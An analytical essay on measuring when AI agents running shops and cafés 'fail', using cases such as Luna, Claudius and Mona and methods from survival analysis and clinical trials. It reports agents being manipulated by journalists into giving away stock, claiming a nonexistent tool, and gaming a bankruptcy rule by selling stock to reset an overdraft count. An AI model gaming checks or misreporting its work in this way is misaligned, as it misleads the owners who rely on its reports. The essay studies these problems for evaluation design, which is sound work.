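The main objection is that the date of a dismissal depends on the boss as well as the worker. At Andon Market, where an agent called Luna was the boss, an employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had written an attendance policy, lost track of it, and spent months issuing warnings. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs, which owns the shop, asked it to check its own policy. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. The date of an agent's dismissal also depends on its owner's patience, money and reasons for running the business.

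### Two vending machines

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the sharpest fall in the shop's value came when it bought a large batch of them. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius said it planned to eliminate discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

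This would be a failure under a floor of zero profit, but Anthropic kept Claudius in the job. Andon Labs gave Claudius better tools, and the two companies later added one agent to design merchandise and another to act as chief executive. The news site Observer reports that the business eventually made a profit and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

Anthropic kept Claudius in the job even though it said it would not hire the agent. The company was running the shop to find out what a model could do, and it could learn that from losses too. If failure means that the owner withdraws the job, Claudius did not fail in the first phase, because an analyst has to go by the owner's actions rather than its statements.

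A similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* did much worse. Its agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they got the agent to give away its entire stock and that the business went bankrupt. The business lost hundreds of dollars.

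Most shopkeepers would dismiss a manager who gave away all the stock, but this agent's customers were journalists trying to trick it, so the result is poor evidence of how long it would have lasted in an ordinary office. When a newsroom switches off such an agent, the run counts as a failure if the reason was the lost stock, and as censored if the reporters had finished their article. The agent's log might look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to ask the owner why the trial ended.

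### A shop whose owners did not expect much profit

Andon Market opened in April 2026. Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund, the two researchers behind *Vending-Bench*, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000, and told it to make a profit. They said they didn't expect the business to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026). Its published financial figures come from several news reports.

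| Date | Reported finances |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | About $13,000 lost |
| Soon after the opening | Costs of $14,300 a month and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000 |
| August 2026 | $62,000 lost |
| Mid-September 2026 | $60,000 of the $100,000 left |

The April figure comes from bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Observer gives the monthly figures, including Luna's estimate of the costs. Entrepreneur takes the August loss from the *New York Times*, and Slashdot quotes the September balance from SFGate, a local news site.

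The last two figures conflict, because a loss of $62,000 would have left $38,000. The writer of one report may have confused the money lost with the money left, or the figures may include different costs. If the August figure is right, the shop had been losing about $12,000 a month since April and would use up the $100,000 in November 2026. If the September figure is right, the loss was about $5,400 a month, and the money would last until August 2027.

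Andon Labs could keep the shop open after either date. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, far more than Luna's whole budget. Backlund told Observer that he hoped to keep Luna running for the length of the lease.

The lease also gives the owners a financial reason to continue. On the early figures, rent presumably made up $7,500 of the $14,300 monthly costs, and Andon Labs would owe it even if the shop closed. Closing would have avoided only the other $6,800 and given up the shop's revenue. The owners would have saved $800 in a month with $6,000 of revenue and lost $1,200 in a month with $8,000. If they could have cancelled the lease at any time, closing would have saved them between $6,300 and $8,300 a month. An owner who cared only about profit might therefore keep Luna under the existing lease but dismiss it under a cancellable one, although its work was the same.

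Andon Labs has other reasons to keep the shop open. Its main business is testing models for AI companies before release, as Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* explains. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing. In September 2026, the company released a preview of Pion, an agent intended to run other people's businesses. Petersson has said it is fine if parts of the automation don't work, because the failures show how far off a fully automated company is.

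The owner's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let m be the shop's monthly profit, b the monthly value to the owner of research and publicity, and c the monthly result if the shop closes, such as −$7,500 when only the rent remains. The owner keeps the shop open as long as

m + b > c

An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell how much of the left-hand side comes from the agent's work and how much from b. For an ordinary shopkeeper, b is close to zero. A survival rate measured in shops owned by an AI research company would therefore be far too high for most other owners.

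### The café and its two managers

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). Mona, an AI agent then using Google's Gemini, managed the staff and stock, while human baristas made the coffee. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS, that it wasn't clear how long the experiment would last, so Mona's job fits the definition of an open-ended role well.

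Business was good at first. Qahwa World reported 50 to 80 customers a day, and PYMNTS reported revenue of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in the first two weeks. But some of the early income was unlikely to recur. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the two-week total includes both payments, they made up more than a quarter of it. By the time of the Associated Press report, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, although Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* notes that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs.

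The café was still open on 12 November 2026, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the language model equalled or exceeded revenue. An owner might close a café for that reason alone, or look for a cheaper model.

Andon Labs reportedly replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 after Gemini had spent $15,000 and brought in $9,000 in sales. These figures need confirmation. The Associated Press figures imply that the café had used more than $16,000 of its budget within weeks of opening, so the $15,000 probably leaves out some set-up costs.

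If the switch happened as reported, whether anything failed depends on the unit at risk, which could be the business or the agent. The business had a single run, which had lasted 208 days by 12 November and was still going. Counting by agent gives two runs, the first ending when Andon Labs removed Gemini and the second beginning that day with GPT-5.5.

Following the business makes sense for the landlord, the baristas and anyone else who mainly wants to know whether the café will be open next year. But it can make agents look more reliable than they are. An owner who replaced a bad agent every month could keep a café open for years, and the record would show one long success.

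Following the agent is more useful to someone choosing a model, but the second agent doesn't start where the first one did. Gemini had to register the business, find suppliers and hire staff. Its successor would have taken over a café that already had permits and trained baristas, but also less money and fewer curious visitors. If it lasted longer than Gemini, that might be because it managed better or just because it had an easier job. A successor that reads its predecessor's notes can also inherit errors in them, such as a wrong stock count.

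### Changes to the model, the prompt and the tools

Owners also change an agent's instructions and tools, so the analyst has to decide which changes create a new agent. Suppose a shop gets new tools on day 100 and a new model on day 200, then closes on day 300 because it is losing money.

| Unit at risk | Length of each run | Failures if every change counts | Failures if only the closure counts |
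|---|---|---|---|
| The business | 300 days | 1 | 1 |
| Each model | 200 and 100 days | 2 | 1 |
| Each combination of model, prompt and tools | 100, 100 and 100 days | 3 | 1 |

The shop traded for 300 days in every case, so the analyst's choices alone triple the failure rate from one per 300 days to one per 100. The last column also assigns the only failure to the final agent, although the first agent may have caused most of the losses.

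Counting every replacement as a failure would be particularly misleading when new models appear often. Petersson told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that Andon Labs would change models as new ones came out and try to use the best available. Under that policy, a competent agent loses its job when an AI company releases a better one, and its length of service mostly reflects the release calendar. (Luna's owners have been slower than this suggests. It opened the shop with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was still using it in August.)

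A reasonable rule is to restart the timing whenever the owner changes the model and to record the reason, counting poor results and routine upgrades as separate outcomes. Repairing a broken checkout tool needn't restart the timing, because any manager would need it fixed. Adding a second agent to stop the first from giving discounts should restart it, because the second agent takes over part of the job. The larger system earned Project Vend's later profits, so they don't show that the original agent, Claudius, would have recovered unaided.

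### How human help postpones failure

People help the agent in all these businesses, and their help can delay any of the other failure events. Andon Labs says in its safety report that its office vending machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff.

An analyst who counted only bankruptcies would miss a case in which an intervention saved a business from a loss hundreds of times larger than its account balance. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. By its own count, the orders would have cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40, while its account held about $1,001. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance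 and then cancelled orders.

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so the shop could stay open even if its agent, Luna, ran out of money. According to bzh.life, the company also obtained the shop's permits. Mona secured its own permits for food handling and outdoor seating, so the two agents did not have quite the same job.

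Staff can also keep sales going when the agent manages badly. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One delivery arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista came in on his day off to receive it, PYMNTS reports. At Andon Market, employee Kaia Rivera said she had to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgot things. Her colleague Felix said it was almost as if he were running the store while an AI had a checklist. If Luna stopped responding for a week, Felix and Rivera could probably keep the shop open, and its sales might barely change.

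The staff also stop the agents' factual errors from doing damage. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks Felix to remove it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until people pointed out that the eggs would explode.

In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published under its name, Luna claims full responsibility for the result, including the store's failure if it fails. But the same post says Luna reported a broken checkout tool to the "Board" because it couldn't work around the problem. The dismissal in August also depended on Andon Labs, whose staff reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.

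The effect on a failure rate can be large. Suppose an agent makes a potentially fatal mistake in any given month with probability q, and people catch a share r of these mistakes in time. The hazard that an analyst observes is then

h = q × (1 − r)

If q is 20% and r is 90%, the monthly hazard is 2%, and the shop has a 78% chance of surviving a year. Without the staff's help, the chance would be 7%. An owner who decided from the good record that the staff no longer needed to watch the agent would be making an expensive mistake.

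Anthropic argues that the economic usefulness of models is limited by their ability to work for days or weeks without needing human intervention, which is a reason to count every rescue as a failure. The happy hour would then count, even though the machine stayed in business. But human managers also get help from accountants, and from staff who tell them when an idea won't work. It is fairer to count only the help that a competent person in the same job would not need. Cancelling the sale of a $1 truck would then count against the agent, but fixing the checkout would not.

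Help also makes it harder to date the owner's decision. When GPT-5 insisted it had a tool that did not exist, Andon Labs warned it of possible intense monitoring, a new underlying model, and a temporary or permanent shutdown. An owner might also take over purchasing one week and pricing the next without announcing that the agent has lost its job. One solution is to list at the start the decisions that make up the role, and to count the job as withdrawn once someone else has made most of them for, say, 14 days in a row. Luna's part in the dismissal would not trigger this rule, because Andon Labs had kept control of personnel matters from the beginning.

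### Closure and failure in human firms

Economists who study small businesses have had the same problem for decades, because public records often show that a firm has disappeared but not why. Watson and Everett discussed it in *Defining Small Business Failure* (1993). Researchers had used "failure" to mean anything from ceasing to trade for any reason to formal bankruptcy, and the broader definitions produce higher failure rates.

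Headd, in *Redefining Business Success* (2003), measured part of the difference with data from the US Census Bureau. About half of new firms with employees survived for more than four years. But about a third of the owners whose businesses had closed said that the business was successful at the time. If that share applied to the firms that closed within four years, only about a third of new firms would have failed by then, instead of half. (This is a rough calculation, because the two figures come from different data sets.)

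A person may close a successful shop to retire or take a better job. An agent has no such reasons, but its owner may close the shop for others, such as the end of a lease or a research project. Headd's approach of asking the owner would therefore also work for agent-run shops, if the analyst asks soon after the closure, before the owner has had time to reinterpret the decision.

The owner should decide separately whether the business failed and whether the agent did. If Andon Labs keeps its shop open until the lease ends in about 2029 and loses money throughout, the founders might reasonably call the project a success because they learned what they wanted to know. Luna, the agent, would still have failed to make a profit, the one thing they asked it to do.

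## One failure event or several

If an owner can reasonably call a shop a success and its agent a failure, one verdict may not be enough. In a single run, the agent can also start relying on a false belief in January, profit can fall below a set minimum in March, and the business can go bankrupt in May. An analyst can track only one of these events, count whichever comes first, or record each separately.

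### One event, chosen in advance

Counting a single event as failure makes results comparable. Bogdanov and colleagues could compare eight models because they counted the same event in every run, the first claim of a reward. They also had a language model sort the reasoning that agents wrote before each claim into seven categories, which describe the failures without changing how many are counted. The reasoning expressed impulse or craving for 42.6% of the claims in the first six steps, compared with 16.0% in the last six.

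Choosing the event in advance also stops the analyst from picking a favourable one later. Fan and colleagues checked their 90 runs for ten recurring mistakes and found each mistake in between 10 and 76 runs. Every model made at least five of the ten, but most avoided at least one. An analyst who chose the event after seeing these results could make any of those models look faultless by picking a mistake it had avoided.

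A single failure event, however, misses other signs of trouble. Fan and colleagues note that their bankruptcy rule detects "realized ruin rather than fragility". An agent would count as a survivor even if it ended the year with its account overdrawn for the ninth morning in a row.

### Whichever event comes first

A composite event avoids this by combining several events and counting the earliest. If T₁ to T_K are the times at which K different events would occur, the failure time is

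T = min(T₁, T₂, …, T_K)

Counting bankruptcy, abandonment and unrecoverable loops all as failure would have detected every well-documented *Vending-Bench* collapse, including those where the agent still had hundreds of dollars in the bank. It also gives the analyst more failures to work with. In *E-Commerce Bench*, bankruptcies alone are too few to rank the models, with ten among 18 models.

But the mildest event in a composite is often the most common, and then it dominates the result. A composite of the ten mistakes that Fan and colleagues describe would fail at least 76 of the 90 runs, because 76 runs repeated a search. The table shows how this can make a comparison misleading, using two hypothetical agents with 100 runs each.

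| First event in the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor stock error | 40 | 20 |
| Lasting stall | 6 | 6 |
| Bankruptcy | 2 | 8 |
| Any of these | 48 | 34 |

Agent B has the lower composite failure rate but four times as many bankruptcies. The bankruptcy counts may also be incomplete, because a run that has a stock error in week 1 and goes bankrupt in week 20 counts only as a stock error.

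Drug trials can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a heart drug halves the number of short hospital stays but has no effect on deaths. If hospital stays are much more common than deaths, a composite of the two will make the drug look very effective. A composite is safest when its events are about equally serious, and the analyst should always publish the count for each event.

### A separate record for each event

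The argument for recording each failure event separately is that people want to know different things. An insurer wants to know how often agents lose the money, while an owner deciding when to check on the business wants the earliest reliable sign of trouble. Readers can also use separate dates to calculate a composite or pick out one event, but they can't recover those dates from a composite.

Cancer researchers often have to choose between counting one failure event and counting several. One of their standard measures, progression-free survival, ends when the disease gets worse or the patient dies, whichever happens first. *Understanding competing risks* recommends an analysis that also records which of the two happened first.

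The main drawback of using several failure events is a higher risk of false findings. If an analyst compares two equally good agents on six independent events, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The best compromise is to record every event but name one as the main event before the first run.

### The mathematics of competing events

Once an analyst records several events, each has its own hazard. Let T be the time of the first event and D its type. The hazard of cause k is the probability that a run ends from that cause in period t, given that it has lasted until then:

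h_k(t) = Pr(T = t and D = k | T ≥ t)

The composite hazard is the sum of these:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … + h_K(t)

The survival function S(t) follows from the composite hazard as before.

*Competing risks and the clinical community* describes the hazards as forces that pull a patient out of a starting state and into one of several final states. To find the share of runs that have ended from cause k by time t, known as its cumulative incidence, the analyst adds up the chance of ending that way in each period:

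F_k(t) = S(0) × h_k(1) + S(1) × h_k(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_k(t)

Here S(0) is 1. Every run has either survived or ended from exactly one cause, so S(t) and all the cumulative incidences add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of going bankrupt each month and an 8% chance of losing its job to another agent. The composite hazard is 10% a month. After a year, 28.2% of such agents are still in charge, 14.4% have gone bankrupt, and 57.4% have been replaced.

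Treating the replacements as ordinary censoring gives a different bankruptcy figure, 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* points out that researchers have read such figures as the event's probability in a world without the other events. Even that reading holds only if people who leave the study would face the same risk as those who stay.

### When owners replace the agents closest to ruin

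Owners who pay attention will break this assumption. Suppose that 20 of 100 shops will certainly go bankrupt next month unless someone steps in. Of the other 80, 5 will also go bankrupt, so the bankruptcy rate without replacements would be 25%. Now suppose the owners replace 20 agents before the month begins.

| | 20 agents replaced at random | 20 agents closest to ruin replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Original agents still in charge | 80 | 80 |
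| Bankruptcies among them | 20 on average | 5 |
| Estimated rate, treating replacement as censoring | 25% | 6% |
| Cumulative incidence of bankruptcy | 20% | 5% |
| Rate if nobody had stepped in | 25% | 25% |

If the owners choose at random, perhaps because a new model has come out, ordinary censoring gives the right answer. If they choose well, it gives 6% instead of 25%.

The cumulative incidence of 5% correctly measures how many agents go bankrupt while their owners watch them this closely. An owner who plans to leave the agent alone needs to know how many would go bankrupt if none were replaced, and the records can't show that. All 20 replaced agents might have recovered, or none of them, so that rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption that competing events are independent "untestable and unjustifiable". If a patient dies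 after a relapse, nobody can observe when the treatment would have killed them.

A simulation removes this obstacle, because the experimenter can restart the dismissed agent from a saved point and see whether it goes bankrupt.

### What clinical trials can and can't teach

Drug regulators faced this problem because patients often switch treatments during a trial. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), is guidance from ICH, the international body through which regulators agree common standards. It separates a patient who switches treatment from one whose outcome is unknown only because the trial has finished. The switch is an "intercurrent event", and researchers have to decide what it means for their question before they design the trial. The end of the trial is ordinary censoring, which is a missing-data problem.

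If an agent runs a shop, the shop corresponds to the patient and the agent to the treatment, so replacing the agent is like switching the patient to another drug. ICH describes several strategies for handling such events, and two of them apply directly.

Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers keep measuring the outcome and ignore the switch. For a shop, that means following the business through every change of agent. This strategy doesn't work for events such as death or the shop's closure, because they leave nothing to measure. Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what would have happened without the switch. ICH's example is a trial that has to offer extra medication for ethical reasons, although the researchers want to know how patients would do without it. Similarly, a shop's owner may want to know how the agent would do without rescues.

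ICH also wants researchers to record an event's reason, size or timing whenever their analysis depends on it. Likewise, an owner who replaces an agent should record why at the time, because the reason is very hard to reconstruct later.

The comparison has limits. A stalled agent, unlike a dead patient, may start work again hundreds of messages later. Patients in a trial mostly fall ill independently, but a hundred shops that use the same model share its weaknesses and could all fail in the same week after one faulty update. The effective sample may then be much smaller than a hundred. Trials also assign treatments at random, while owners choose their agents and may give the easiest shops to the cheapest agents.

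### Whether an early event can stand in for a later one

Bankruptcies can take months, so it would be useful to count an earlier event, such as an overdraft, instead. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 17 of the 90 runs were overdrawn at some point, and 10 of those 17 (59%) went bankrupt. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 78%. That interval is too narrow, because the 17 runs came from only seven models and runs of the same model tend to be similar.

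Part of the association comes from the rule itself. A run must be overdrawn for one morning before it can be overdrawn for ten, so all ten bankrupt runs had to be among the 17. With no grace period, as in *YC-Bench*, all 17 would have gone bankrupt. The 59% therefore describes these models under a ten-day rule and would probably change in a business with a different overdraft limit.

A proposed stand-in should pass three tests:

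1. It predicts the later failure among runs that the analyst didn't use to choose it.
2. It predicts equally well for different agents. Overdrafts do badly here, because three of the seven models that were ever overdrawn, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never went bankrupt.
3. When a change makes the early event rarer, the later failure becomes rarer by the expected amount.

Many plausible stand-ins would fail the third test. In the earlier example of 100 shops, 40 agents held a persistent false belief. Sixty percent of their shops stopped selling for good, compared with 10% of the rest, for a total of 30 failures. Suppose a better stock report cuts the number of agents with false beliefs from 40 to 10. If the beliefs were causing the extra failures, the total should fall to about 15 (60% of 10 plus 10% of 90). If it stays near 30, the beliefs were only a symptom of weak agents, and the report has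 removed a useful warning sign without making the shops less likely to fail.

An experimenter can run this test on overdrafts by having the program move all the money in the wallet to the bank every night and checking whether bankruptcies fall along with overdrafts.

### Agents that know the rule

An agent can sometimes delay a failure event by reading the rule that defines it, whereas a patient can't delay death that way. The agent can do this without intending to deceive, since knowing that ten overdrawn mornings will end the run gives it good reason to avoid the tenth.

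In the Qwen3.5-Plus run that went bankrupt in May, the agent sold off most of its stock the day before the limit. If the sale had raised about ¥4,000 more, the count would have gone back to zero, and the run would have been classed as surviving, with one store and very little left to sell.

A business can be overdrawn many times before it goes bankrupt. The published average and spread for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply that one of its bankrupt runs was overdrawn on about 62 mornings, not counting the last. No streak before the final one can have lasted more than nine mornings, so the balance must have recovered at least six times. A bankruptcy count leaves out these earlier overdrafts and recoveries.

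Fan and colleagues designed some of their measures so that an agent can't do well by avoiding work. They score fraud by the share of spending that goes to fraudulent suppliers. If they had used the share of fraudulent deals refused, an agent could have scored well by never looking for suppliers. They also report how many negotiations end in a deal alongside the prices the agent gets, because otherwise an agent could make one excellent purchase and abandon the other negotiations. Similarly, a failure rule that an agent can easily satisfy, such as a limit on silent turns, needs a second measure that only real trade can satisfy, such as profit from sales.

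Keeping the rule secret would reduce avoidance, but it would also mean judging the agent by a standard it never saw. An experimenter can instead measure avoidance by disclosing the rule in half the runs. If disclosure reduces bankruptcies and raises profits, it has helped the agent do its job. If bankruptcies fall but sales and profits don't improve, the agent has probably learned only to avoid triggering the rule.

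### Matching the event to the purpose

| Purpose | Event | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Insuring losses | Each event that leads to a claim | Cumulative incidence of each, with owners supervising as they normally do |
| Scheduling human checks | The earliest event that reliably precedes serious harm | Its hazard, and the time left to act |
| Comparing models | One event, fixed in advance, in the same simulation | Survival curves without any human help |
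| Leaving an agent unattended | Any failure or any rescue | Composite survival |

An insurer multiplies the cumulative incidence of each event by its cost and adds the results. In the example with monthly hazards of 2% for bankruptcy and 8% for replacement, suppose a bankruptcy costs $100,000 and a replacement $10,000. The expected cost over a year is then 0.144 × $100,000 + 0.574 × $10,000, or about $20,100. The insurer couldn't use the composite rate of 72% to set a premium, because it doesn't distinguish a $10,000 loss from a $100,000 one.

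The time between the early event and the later one matters most for scheduling checks. Under a ten-morning rule, a weekly check of the bank balance will always fall within the first seven mornings of a fatal streak, which leaves at least three days to act. A fortnightly check could miss the streak.

### A written specification for one shop

The specification below is for a hypothetical office shop with $20,000 in capital and $100 a day in fixed costs. A single shop gives only a date of failure, so owners who want a failure rate would need to apply the same specification to many shops.

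Some of its rules require people to read the agent's log, and the analyst should check that these readers agree. Bogdanov and colleagues did this for their seven categories. Two of them reviewed 200 of the language model's labels and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to keep the agent and how often to check on it |
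| Unit | One agent (a model with its instructions and tools), from the day it takes charge. A new model starts a new run, as does a second agent that takes over part of the job. A repaired tool doesn't |
| Main event | Gross profit, meaning sales minus the cost of the goods sold, averages less than $100 a day |
| Window | A 28-day average that stays below $100 for 14 days in a row, counted from day 60 to allow for a slow start |
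| Onset and confirmation | The first and last of those 14 days. The analyst also notes when daily profit first dropped |
| Other events, from day 1 | A negative bank balance for ten days in a row; three days without useful action while stock or orders need attention; any action based on false payment details; any other false belief that would cost over $200 a week and lasts a day after contrary evidence is available |
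| Data | Bank statements, till records, a weekly stock count by a person, and the agent's full log. The agent's own reports don't count as evidence of profit or stock |
| Who judges | A program applies the numerical rules. Two people who don't know which model is in charge judge the rest from the log, and a third settles disagreements |
| When a person steps in | The owner records the date, the reason and the decision. Profit stops counting towards the agent's average while a person controls orders or prices. If a person makes most of the decisions for 14 days in a row, the agent's run ends on the first of those days, as a competing event |
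| Routine upgrades | Ordinary censoring if the owner fixed the date in advance, otherwise a competing event |
| End of observation | Day 365. A run still going then is censored |
| Disclosure | The agent receives the full specification |

Suppose the agent takes charge of the shop on 1 March. On 10 June it starts acting on the false belief that its main supplier has closed, although the supplier is still emailing it. The shop begins to lose several hundred dollars a week in sales. The average profit falls below $100 on 2 July. On 9 July the owner takes over ordering and pricing and doesn't hand them back.

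The false belief has an onset date of 10 June and a confirmation date of 11 June. The agent's run ends on 9 July, which the analyst can confirm on 22 July. The main event never occurs, because profit had been below the floor for only seven of the required 14 days when the owner stepped in. An analyst who treated 9 July as ordinary censoring would assume that this agent had the same prospects as agents whose owners saw no reason to step in.
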